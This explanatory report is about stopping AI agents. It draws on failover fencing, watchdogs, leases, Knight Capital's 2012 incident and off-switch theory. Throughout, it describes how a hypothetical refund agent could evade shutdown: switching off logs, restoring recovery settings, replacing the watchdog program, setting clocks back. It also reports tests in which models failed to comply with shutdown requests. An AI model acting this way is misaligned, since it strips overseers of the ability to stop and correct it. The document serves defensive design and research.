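### Evidence that the agent has halted

A log written by the agent can show that a stop failed, but not that it worked. If an entry from 21:30 records a new refund, the stop at 21:04 probably failed, since the agent has little reason to invent such an entry. If there are no entries after 21:04, the agent may have halted, or it may have switched off its log and kept running.

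For each piece of evidence, the engineer can ask whether a running agent could have produced it too:

| Evidence | Could the agent still be running? |
|---|---|
| Its log contains the entry "stopped" | Yes, it can write this at any time |
| Its log has no new entries | Yes, if it has switched the log off |
| Witnesses confirm that nobody has changed the log | Yes, if it acts without logging |
| The bank has seen no refunds for an hour | Yes, if it is waiting or using another route |
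| The bank refuses its credential | Yes, but it can't pay refunds with that credential |

An hour without refunds is stronger evidence that the agent has stopped if it had been paying them frequently. If it paid three false refunds an hour on average, at random times, a running agent would still have about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of paying none in an hour, and about a 0.25% chance of paying none in two hours. If it paid a thousand a minute, a few seconds without refunds would be enough. These figures assume that a running agent carries on as before, so they don't apply if it has paused and will resume tomorrow.

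The refused credential is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to do. It is like the smartcard in DigiNotar's vault, which showed that one service had not been misused even though the intruder controlled its server. The engineer can test this by using the agent's old credential to send a one-cent refund from her own computer, which the bank should refuse. She should also ask the bank for a list of every credential that can still move money, in case the agent has a second one.

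She then has to do the same for the email account, the rented servers and anything else the agent can use to act, working from a list the agent didn't write. Where she can't withdraw access, she has to rely on outside sensors and wait. The bank's refusal proves only that the agent can't pay refunds at that moment. If a recovery routine can request a new credential, the refunds could start again as soon as she finishes checking.

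## Control of recovery: Knight Capital in 2012 and failover in server clusters

Recovery is whatever restarts, restores or replaces a system after it has stopped. It can undo a stop, and it can also do harm while a system is still running if people restore an old version that is more dangerous than the new one. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

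### The eighth server

Knight's order program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop when an order was complete.

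In July 2012, Knight prepared to replace Power Peg with code for a new type of order. To switch on the new code, the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code on its eight servers a few at a time, but a technician missed one. The company didn't require a colleague to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

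At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, a group of employees had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information. In 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

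### Forty-five minutes without a stop

Senior staff saw the unwanted shares pile up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, which the total passed within the first second if it grew at a steady rate. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop SMARS from sending orders. Elsewhere in the company, one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

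Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading. They didn't need to know what was wrong to disconnect it, and could have looked for the fault afterwards. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting SMARS after five minutes might have limited the loss to roughly $50 million, though the amount also depended on how prices moved.

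Instead, Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was running, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders were still arriving with the flag that switched on Power Peg in the old code, so the fault spread from the eighth server to the others. Undoing the latest change is still a reasonable first guess when something breaks after an update.

The old version had seemed safe for years because no order had carried the flag. Knight had changed the program and the orders together, but it undid only the change to the program, which created a combination that nobody had tested. A proper fallback would have included a way to reject the new orders, and Knight would have tested it before 1 August. The ticket company has a further problem, because its agent would choose which version to restore.

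Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after using test data to rehearse its disaster recovery over a weekend. On Monday morning, one trading desk was still calculating prices from that data. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system concerned. The SEC criticised Knight because these changes would prevent only an exact repetition. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million over the 2012 incident, without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

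### Why stopped software comes back

Even if someone at Knight had stopped the program quickly, it might have restarted. Companies install several layers of software to keep a service running unattended, and each layer can undo a stop made at a lower one.

The lowest layer is a supervisor, a program that starts other programs and restarts them if they end. Most Linux servers use one called systemd. If the ticket company's engineer kills the agent's process directly, systemd can start it again within a second or so, depending on its settings. If she stops the agent through systemd instead, it stays off, but possibly only until the server restarts.

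An orchestrator does the same for a whole group of servers. Kubernetes, a widely used one, keeps a specified number of copies of a program running. If the number is three and the engineer deletes one copy, Kubernetes starts another, perhaps on a different server. To stop the program, she has to set the number to zero. Even then, a tool that regularly reapplies the company's stored settings may change it back to three.

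Many companies also keep a standby copy of an important service, which takes over if the main one fails. Engineers call this failover. ClusterLabs' *Pacemaker Explained* lists recovery from failed servers and services among the main features of Pacemaker, an open-source program that manages groups of servers.

| What the engineer stops | What brings the agent back | What she has to change |
|---|---|---|
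| The agent's process | The supervisor on the same server | The instruction to keep it running |
| One server | The orchestrator, on another server | The number of copies |
| The whole site | The standby copy, at another site | The rule for taking over |

She should start at the bottom of the table and work up, because anything she stops at a lower level stays stopped only until a higher level replaces it. An agent that runs the company's recovery has permission to change all three settings back. Until she withdraws that permission, the settings can't prevent restarts the way the mechanic's padlock does.

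### Cutting off a server that doesn't answer

Failover has a problem similar to the one in this story. Suppose the ticket company keeps its bookings on a main server with a standby, and the standby stops receiving signals from the main server. The main server may have crashed, or the cable between them may have come loose while the main server goes on selling tickets. If the standby takes over in the second case, both servers sell the same seats, a failure engineers call a split brain.

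The standby can't solve this by sending a stop command, because a server that doesn't answer may not obey either. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing*, from a company that supplies Linux software, warns that an unresponsive server may still be using the data. The remedy is fencing, which means cutting a computer off from power, storage or network so that it can't act, whatever its software does. Red Hat's *Fencing* gives the alternative name STONITH, for "Shoot The Other Node In The Head". (A node is one server in a group, or cluster.)

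The cluster first tells a fence device, such as a network-controlled power switch, to cut off the main server, and starts the standby only after receiving confirmation. According to Red Hat, no other cluster operation may run during this process. In an older Red Hat system, the shared file system also suspends its work until fencing is confirmed. If fencing fails, the service may stay down, which the designers prefer to two servers damaging the same data.

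Under Red Hat's rules, a fence device must not depend on the cluster's own network, because a network failure is one of the reasons for using it. At least one device must also have a different power supply from its target. Many servers contain a small management computer that can switch them off, but if it loses power along with the server, it can't confirm that the server is off, and the cluster can't tell whether the server is off or only unreachable.

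The fencing device must also work when its target is malfunctioning. According to Red Hat, a device that logs in to the server and sends it a shutdown command may be good enough for a test but never for real use. The ticket company's stop command has the same weakness, because it goes to software that the agent maintains. For the same reason, Red Hat expects fencing to cut the power outright rather than start an orderly shutdown, which the server's own software would have to carry out.

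These rules protect a healthy cluster against one broken server. They are less use against an agent that administers the cluster:

- Any server can normally fence any other, provided that it belongs to a majority that can still communicate. An agent in control of two servers out of three could switch off the third.
- A single setting disables fencing altogether.
- SUSE's *Configuring Node Fencing in a High Availability Cluster* (2026), from another Linux supplier, notes that the cluster stores a fence device's password as plain text if an administrator enters it in the usual way. An agent that can read the password could turn the power back on.

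The company can buy the same kind of power switch and keep it outside the cluster, with an account that only people can use.

It also has to change what the switch does. By default, fencing reboots a server, since clusters exist to keep services available and many faults disappear after a restart. For a lasting stop, the action has to be set to "off". Cutting only the server's network or storage access comes closer to a manual reset, because Red Hat expects an administrator to find and correct the fault and then restart the server. Some devices then also need an explicit command to restore the server's access. Leaving the power on may also preserve evidence in the server's memory. But the agent's program keeps running, and it can still act through any connection that the fence doesn't cover.

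### A timer inside the server

A fence device doesn't work if the command can't reach it, but a hardware watchdog doesn't need a command. It is a timer circuit inside the server that resets the machine when its countdown runs out. A program restarts the countdown at regular intervals, so the machine resets if that program crashes or freezes.

*The Linux Watchdog driver API* (Weingel, 2002) describes two weaknesses. Software can switch off many watchdogs by closing the connection to them, unless an administrator has chosen a setting called "nowayout". Also, the program that resets the timer may do nothing but send a signal every ten seconds, which shows only that the server can still run that program. A better program would first check that the website responds, but this check would not detect a website that responds while paying out false refunds.

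Watchdog timers can replace a power switch in a cluster. SUSE's *Changing the Configuration of SBD* (2026) describes a method called storage-based death. Every server has a slot on a shared disk, where the other servers can leave an order to reset. A small program on each server reads that server's slot and keeps the watchdog timer from running out. The program resets the server if it finds an order or loses its connection to the disk. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and the watchdog resets the server.

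The other servers don't detect any of this, so they wait until it must have happened. SUSE sets this wait to at least twice the watchdog's countdown, and allows at least 20% more than the wait for the whole operation. With a 20-second countdown, the cluster would wait 40 seconds and allow at least 48 seconds in total, though SUSE (2012) suggests allowing 90.

The wait reliably confirms that the server has stopped if the server is merely broken. But an agent that administers the server could replace the small program with one that ignores the orders and keeps resetting the watchdog. After 40 seconds the cluster would start the standby while the first server was still running. A watchdog also restarts the machine rather than leaving it off, so SUSE has to delay the restarted server to keep it from rejoining before the other servers treat the fencing as complete.

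### Permission that runs out

Railways treated a missing signal as a signal to stop long before there were computers. If a train broke down on London's Metropolitan Railway in 1898, the guard walked back at least three-quarters of a mile and clipped detonators, small explosive charges, to the rail. The wheels of the next train set them off, and its driver had to stop before going on with caution. If no further signal followed the explosion, the rule book, which Perez consulted at the London Transport Museum, required the driver to treat its absence as "equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal".

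But the silence had this meaning only after an explosion. If the guard forgot the detonators, the rule gave the next driver no reason to stop. A lease closes this gap because every silence counts. It is a permission to act that expires unless someone else renews it, like Nitzberg's message every minute. (Some researchers want AI chips to need a licence that expires in the same way.)

Gray and Cheriton proposed the method in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep copies of shared files. A workstation receives a file with a lease of, say, ten seconds, and until the lease expires the server won't change the file without the workstation's approval. Before installing a new version, the server requests approval from every workstation that holds a lease on the file. If it can't reach one, it waits for that workstation's lease to expire. A broken workstation can therefore delay the change by ten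 seconds at most.

The ticket company could follow the same order. The engineer first asks the bank to block the agent. If her message doesn't get through, the agent's lease runs out anyway.

In Gray and Cheriton's design, a server that crashes and loses its record of which leases it has granted must wait for the longest possible lease to expire before it allows any changes. A permission server for an AI agent needs a stricter rule, because it may also have lost the record of a stop order. After a crash, it should renew nothing until a person tells it to.

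Short leases need not add much network traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for checking files to a tenth of that needed to check at every use. Total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. The measurements were of workstations reading files in the 1980s, but a ticket company's refunds are hardly more demanding for a modern server.

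### The longest time to a halt

The length of the lease limits how long the agent can continue after the engineer decides to stop it. Suppose the permission server signs a lease with a fixed expiry time, the agent attaches the lease to every refund, and the bank checks it. If the engineer tells the permission server to stop renewing the lease, the agent can issue refunds only until the current one expires.

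In the worst case, the server renewed the lease just before she gave the order, so it has its full length, L, still to run. The bank's clock may be behind the permission server's by up to ε, so the bank may accept refunds until L + ε. A refund that it accepts at the last moment then takes up to W to complete. The longest time to a halt is

T = L + ε + W

With a lease of 60 seconds, a clock error of one second and ten seconds to complete a refund, T is 71 seconds. The table shows what other leases would mean if the agent pays a thousand refunds a minute:

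| Lease | Longest time to a halt | Refunds the bank may still accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 21 seconds | 180 |
| 1 minute | 71 seconds | 1,000 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 11 seconds | 10,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 11 seconds | 60,000 |

The lease makes up most of the total, so it is usually the first thing to shorten. But with a short lease, a brief fault can stop the service by mistake. If the server renews a one-minute lease every 15 seconds, refunds pause for more than a moment only when four renewals in a row are lost. If 1% of messages were lost at random, this would happen about once in 50 years. An outage of the permission server is a greater worry, because one lasting more than a minute would stop all refunds.

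Two design mistakes can make T much longer than the formula suggests. One is to measure the lease's duration from its arrival instead of giving it a fixed expiry time. An agent that controls the network could then hold back ten one-minute renewals and use them one after another to gain ten minutes. The other is to exchange the lease for a permission that lasts longer. If the bank issues a 15-minute access code for a valid lease, the agent can get a new code in the lease's last second and continue for another 15 minutes.

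W also needs a limit. If the agent can schedule refunds a week ahead, W is a week unless the bank checks the lease again when it pays them.

### Who checks the lease

The formula depends on the bank checking the lease. Leaving the check to the agent's own program would be simpler but unsafe, even if the program works as intended. Kleppmann (2016) explains why in a critique of Redlock, a locking method. A program can check its lease, find it valid and then pause before it acts, for instance while the computer frees unused memory. Such pauses have lasted several minutes. If the lease expires during the pause, the program resumes without detecting the gap and acts anyway. Checking again just before the action doesn't help, because the pause can come after that check too.

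The network can cause the same problem. In an incident at GitHub, a site where programmers share code, messages took about 90 seconds to arrive. With a pause P and a network delay D, the longest time becomes

T = L + ε + P + D + W

A three-minute pause (P) and a 90-second delay (D) would raise the 71 seconds to 341, or nearly six minutes. The total has no maximum, because neither P nor D has an upper limit. If the bank checks the lease when a refund arrives, both terms drop out of the total, because the bank rejects any refund that arrives after the lease expires.

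Some storage systems can't judge expiry times reliably. Kleppmann's solution for them is a fencing token, a number that increases each time somebody takes out a lease. Here is his example, with two copies of the ticket company's agent:

1. The first copy takes out a lease and receives the number 33. It then pauses, and the lease expires.
2. A replacement takes out a new lease and receives 34. It writes to the storage, which records 34 as the highest number so far.
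3. The first copy resumes and, unaware that its lease has expired, tries to write with the number 33.
4. The storage compares 33 with 34 and refuses.

The method doesn't use a clock, so pauses and delays of any length don't affect it. Several products use the idea. Hazelcast, a system for sharing data between servers, has a lock that issues such numbers, and etcd, a database for cluster settings, comes with a small demonstration in which the storage rejects an old lock holder. Both rely on the outside service to reject old holders.

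The storage rejects 33 only after it has received 34. In failover, the replacement presents 34. If the engineer wants to stop the agent permanently and starts no replacement, 33 remains the highest number and the storage keeps accepting it. She has to obtain the next number herself and present it to the storage. After that, the lease server must refuse to give the agent a higher one.

The agent could also make up a number, since nothing in a plain fencing token prevents a program from sending 1,000. The numbers protect against a slow holder. Gray and Cheriton likewise promise correct results only for failures that aren't "Byzantine", meaning failures in which a part behaves arbitrarily or sends false information. To guard against an agent that might send false numbers, the lease server has to sign each number and the storage has to check the signature.

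### Whose clock, and whose heartbeat

An expiry time is reliable only if the clock used to check it is reliable. Kleppmann gives an example in which Redlock, a locking algorithm, runs on five servers, and a program needs a majority of them to get a lock. The first program gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so the lock expires early there, and a second program gets it from C, D and E. Both programs now have a majority, so both hold the lock. Redlock's inventor published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusions.

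In this example the clock jumps by accident, but he notes that an administrator can also set it by hand. The agent can't change the bank's clock, but if the ticket company's own payment server checks the lease, the agent can keep setting that server's clock back, and ε then has no limit. It could use the same method against the expiry dates on updates.

The other assumption is that whoever renews the lease has a reason to. Many systems renew automatically as long as they receive a heartbeat, a regular message showing that a program is still running, but a misbehaving program can still send heartbeats. Knight's eighth server ran at full speed for all 45 minutes, so a lease that depended on its heartbeat would have been renewed every time.

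Renewal should therefore depend on a check of what the system has done. The SEC mentions that Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If a separate computer had made this comparison and renewed a ten-second lease only while the numbers matched, and the exchanges had refused orders without a lease, SMARS could have traded for about 11 seconds after the opening, allowing for a one-second clock error. At the average rate, it would have made some 16,000 unwanted trades instead of 4 million and lost about $2 million instead of $460 million.

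For the ticket company, the permission server could compare the bank's count of refunds with the railway's count of returned tickets. The agent must not supply either number or run the permission server, so it also can't restart that server after a crash. The comparison would have caught the false refunds within about a minute, but it would still miss vouchers that the agent promises by email.

A person could renew the lease instead, after reviewing everything the agent has done. But people can't do this every minute, and an hour-long lease could let 60,000 false refunds through. Somebody who has approved the same request 500 times also probably won't look closely at the next one. So the company will have to rely mostly on automatic comparisons, which leave gaps, and would be safer with an agent that had no reason to look for those gaps.

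## Designing an AI system that accepts being stopped

An agent can't finish a task after somebody switches it off, so staying on helps with almost any task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee once it has been switched off. This gives an agent a reason to look for gaps in its controls, even if it has no survival instinct. For about a decade, researchers have tried to design agents without this incentive. They mostly use the language of decision theory, in which an agent "prefers" an outcome if it reliably chooses actions that lead to it, whether or not it feels anything.

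### A machine that may be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

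Suppose the ticket company's agent is about to pay a batch of refunds. They are worth +10 to the company if they are genuine and −10 if they are false, and the agent puts the chance that they are genuine at 0.6. The engineer can tell which they are. The agent's three choices are worth:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the engineer is worth 4 more than acting because she blocks the refunds that would lose money. The agent gains only because her decision depends on whether the refunds are genuine. If it were switched off at random instead, the agent would have no reason to keep the switch.

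The gain from deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. Let p be the agent's probability that the refunds are genuine and e the probability that the engineer decides wrongly. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e). If p is above one half, the agent should defer only if e is below 1 − p, which means it considers the engineer less likely to be wrong than itself.

| Agent's certainty (p) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Error rate at which the gain is gone |
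|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes a machine should overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is 99% sure its refunds are correct will also overrule an engineer who errs 2% of the time, even if its confidence is unfounded. This is a serious weakness, because people most need to be able to stop an agent when it is confidently wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot learning from a fallible person's stated preferences leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

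Making the agent doubt everything doesn't solve this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot with too much uncertainty keeps deferring and is too inefficient to be useful. In the game, the robot can also learn what the person wants only from how the person uses the switch. If the ticket agent could consult the railway's records instead, it might disable the switch, check the records and decide for itself, a possibility that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

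### A learner that disregards interruptions

A machine can also learn from experience to avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go outside. In the same way, a robot could learn to disable its off switch.

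Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning already does this. It values each step by the best action available next, so an action the person forces on the robot doesn't distort its estimates. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if the person forced it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by substituting the action the robot would have chosen itself.

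Their guarantee applies only in the long run. The robot has to explore its surroundings, so it must sometimes carry on when a person presses the button, though less often over time. In their proof for an idealised agent, the chance of carrying on at step t is 1/log(t + 1), which is still about 7% after a million steps. They also leave open whether the approach works for policy search, which includes the usual trial-and-error methods for training language models.

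A bigger problem for the ticket company is that such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. If it plans as though nobody will ever stop it, it loses nothing when an update breaks the stop software.

### Why useful agents care about the button

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why these requirements are hard to meet together.

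An agent may be able to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or leave it alone. Under some modest conditions, such as having consistent preferences and thinking one step ahead, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. To be safe, the agent has to have no preference either way.

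The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will seldom be so neutral. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal, it can be neutral about at most six of these pairs. For example, if three facts in a short run are exactly as good as two in a long run, then four in a short run must be better than two in a long one. In at least 30 pairs, the agent prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button.

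The third theorem concerns patience. A useful agent should be willing to give up discovering 50 facts now to discover 101 later. Thornley shows that such an agent would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to control the shutdown button.

Developers could train the agent not to interfere with the shutdown button, but Thornley argues that they can penalise only the kinds of interference they think of. Nobody can yet tell whether the agent has learned a general rule or a list of forbidden acts, or whether it would still comply if it had a stronger incentive to interfere than any in training.

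In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the theorems ignore how a request to stop can change what an agent prefers to do. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to stop gives an agent evidence that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also prefer to comply. This is a good reason not to read the theorems as predicting that every capable agent will resist. But the objection assumes that the agent cares what the engineer wants and believes she has a good reason, and the ticket company can't easily check either assumption.

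Thornley has been exploring another approach, an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave this way in a game where they collect coins on a grid. The agents collect almost as many coins as possible for any given length of game, but they choose the length at random, even when a longer game would bring far more coins. A ticket agent of this kind might do nothing to fix a fault that would soon take it offline.

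### Ranking the stop command above everything else

Another approach rewards the agent for finishing tasks but rewards it more for obeying a stop command. Suppose the ticket agent gets a bonus of 100 for obeying and 30 for each task it finishes. It stops if it has three tasks left, worth 90, but carries on if it has four, worth 120. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed for it to carry on. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 10, so good and bad work would score the same.

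In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the agent two scores. The first records whether it obeys the current command, and the second records the value of its tasks. The agent uses the second score only to choose between options that tie on the first, a rule philosophers call lexical priority. No number of tasks can then outweigh a stop command, and the agent has no reason to switch itself off when the command is to carry on.

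Strict priorities cause trouble when the consequences of an action are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with "do not kill" as its highest rule might refuse to fetch a coffee by car, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a stop command easier to handle because its meaning is relatively clear, as long as the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state. For example, a pilot can take over when the autopilot switches off.

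But in their model the agent chooses whether to stop, and stopping always works. Almost every update the ticket agent installs has a small chance of breaking the stop software. If its highest aim is to keep that software working, it should refuse every such update. If it only has to put obeying the stop commands it receives above its other aims, it can still install an update that prevents commands from reaching it.

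Developers also have to get the ranking into the agent. Benavoli and colleagues prefer to build it in, because an agent that learns it from examples may learn only part of it. A language model gets most of its behaviour from training, so developers have no single line of code where they could write the ranking.

### A system whose main goal is to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops earlier proposals to give an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. As long as the system can't reach the off switch, it does the work. If it becomes powerful enough to escape its restrictions, it switches itself off, as a safety valve opens under high pressure.

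Conitzer places the system inside two barriers, with the off switch between them. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any dangerous ability is enough to get through it. For example, the developers could tell the system about a website that shuts it down as soon as anyone visits. If the system ever gained unrestricted access to the internet, it should visit that site first.

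He sets out four assumptions under which nobody would ever create a dangerous system:

1. The developers have anticipated every dangerous ability, so that the inner barrier responds to all of them.
2. Abilities grow gradually, so that a less dangerous system triggers the valve first.
3. The system really does switch itself off at once.
4. People then stop building more powerful ones.

Conitzer himself calls these assumptions rather strong. The fourth looks especially doubtful, because a company whose system keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and restart the system. He also worries that a system might do damage while trying to reach the switch, or that people might come to depend on a system that later finds a way to shut itself down.

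The ticket company couldn't use this design yet, because its agent has the administrator password and would switch itself off almost immediately. The company would first have to remove the agent's control over the stop mechanism, which it should do anyway.

### What models do when someone tells them to stop

In 2025 tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models failed to comply with a shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad, who reviews the tests, objects that they used a single artificial scenario, in which the models were solving maths problems and carrying on did no serious harm. The instructions were also arguably ambiguous, since the models had been told to complete the task. When the models were explicitly told to allow the shutdown, only Grok 4 still failed to comply at a high rate. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated non-compliance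 in three leading models by making the instructions even clearer.

Newer tests use more varied situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of 150 computing tasks, 50 of them from real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models didn't stop after about one request in fifty. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop, often because they put unfinished work first.

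On one of the three sets of tasks, Biyani and colleagues also sent requests without a signature and hid false stop requests in files that the models read:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
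| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the signature, but ignored almost a quarter of requests when it couldn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped either way, but it also stopped for most of the false requests. Some apparent resistance is therefore caution about who is asking, and a signed stop command would help the ticket company more than a more obedient model would. These tests are also artificial, because in this set of tasks the models responded to a recording and nothing they ordered took effect.

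Developers now write down how they expect their models to behave. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, as reported by THE Journal, an education technology magazine. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, which is similar to the ranking that Benavoli and colleagues propose but is stated in ordinary language. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October, is broader. It makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of a model's behaviour and places the model under human oversight. Such documents give trainers a target, but Thornley's doubts about what a model actually learns also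 apply to them.

### Why acceptance and an outside stop need each other

Most of these proposals assume a working shutdown button. Thornley, for example, assumes that the button's signal shuts the agent down, and asks only whether the agent will leave the button alone. Safety engineers, by contrast, have usually built a reliable stop and assumed that the machine won't interfere with it.

*Human Control* (2023) treats the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events, so a person's command can shut the agent down whatever the agent decides. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a critique of the approach behind the off-switch game, calls for a shutdown module that is small and simple enough for engineers to verify. The module should work even if the designers made large mistakes elsewhere, and the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it and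 a slight incentive to keep it.

Suppose the ticket agent ignores one stop command in fifty, and the bank fails to block its credential once in a hundred attempts. If these failures are independent, both happen together once in 5,000 attempts. But if the agent can change the engineer's route to the bank, whatever makes it ignore her command may also lead it to disable that route. In the worst case, the combined stop then fails once in fifty attempts, as often as if the company relied on the agent's acceptance alone. Acceptance therefore adds most when the company can block the credential even if the agent resists.

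A cooperative agent can do things that an outside switch can't, such as finishing a payment, cancelling tasks it has scheduled and listing the programs it has started. But it can't do them if it has crashed or misunderstood the command, and a recovery routine could restart it even if it stopped willingly. The engineer should therefore ask the agent to stop, but a timer outside the agent's control should still revoke its credential, however it replies.

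## Stop functions in software for AI agents, measured

Most companies build the program around their AI model with a framework, which is ready-made code that passes the model's requests to tools, such as a function that pays refunds, and returns the results. Most frameworks have functions for stopping an agent, and the ticket company's engineer would probably try these first. *Stop Means Stop*, a study Sajjad Khan published in July 2026, examined six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none stopped an agent as reliably as an operator would expect.

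### What the functions seem to promise

A run is one execution of the agent on one task. Pausing for approval makes a run wait until a person says yes or no. Cancelling ends a run early, and a timeout ends it when it takes too long. Khan tested whether these functions meet four conditions:

1. While a run waits for a decision, no consequential action takes effect.
2. If the person says no, the action never happens.
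3. When a run resumes, it doesn't repeat an action it has already carried out.
4. After a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more takes effect.

The conditions cover actions with consequences outside the program, such as payments and emails, so an agent may still look up a timetable during a pause. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, describes its approval function as a way to "pause graph execution" (the graph is the network of steps the agent works through). An engineer could easily conclude from this that nothing else happens until she answers the approval request.

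### Four ways to miss a stop

A real model may behave differently on each run, which makes failures hard to trace, so Khan wrote minimal programs in which a fixed script replaces the model. Each program's action only adds a line to a log. He defined in advance which entries would count as a violation, such as one made between the start of a pause and the decision. He repeated every test in at least three separate environments and got the same results.

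In Khan's tests, all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action paused only the branch waiting for approval and let parallel actions continue. Suppose the ticket agent requests approval for a €400 refund and, in the same step, emails the customer that the money is on its way. The engineer rejects the refund, but the email has already gone. A faster engineer would not have helped, because the parallel action in the tests finished before anyone could have answered.

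He also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, which runs steps in rounds. All 577 consequential actions in the same round as the pause took effect. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval took effect, nor did any of the 331 in later rounds. Developers can therefore avoid the fault in LangGraph by putting each consequential action after its approval and having no consequential actions in the same round as an approval.

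An agent can also repeat an action when it resumes. Suppose it pays a customer €5 in compensation and then, in the same step, asks an engineer to approve a €400 refund. When the engineer answers, LangGraph restarts the step from the beginning, so the agent pays the €5 again. LangChain's documentation describes this behavior and tells developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat. Three other frameworks save finished work and don't repeat it.

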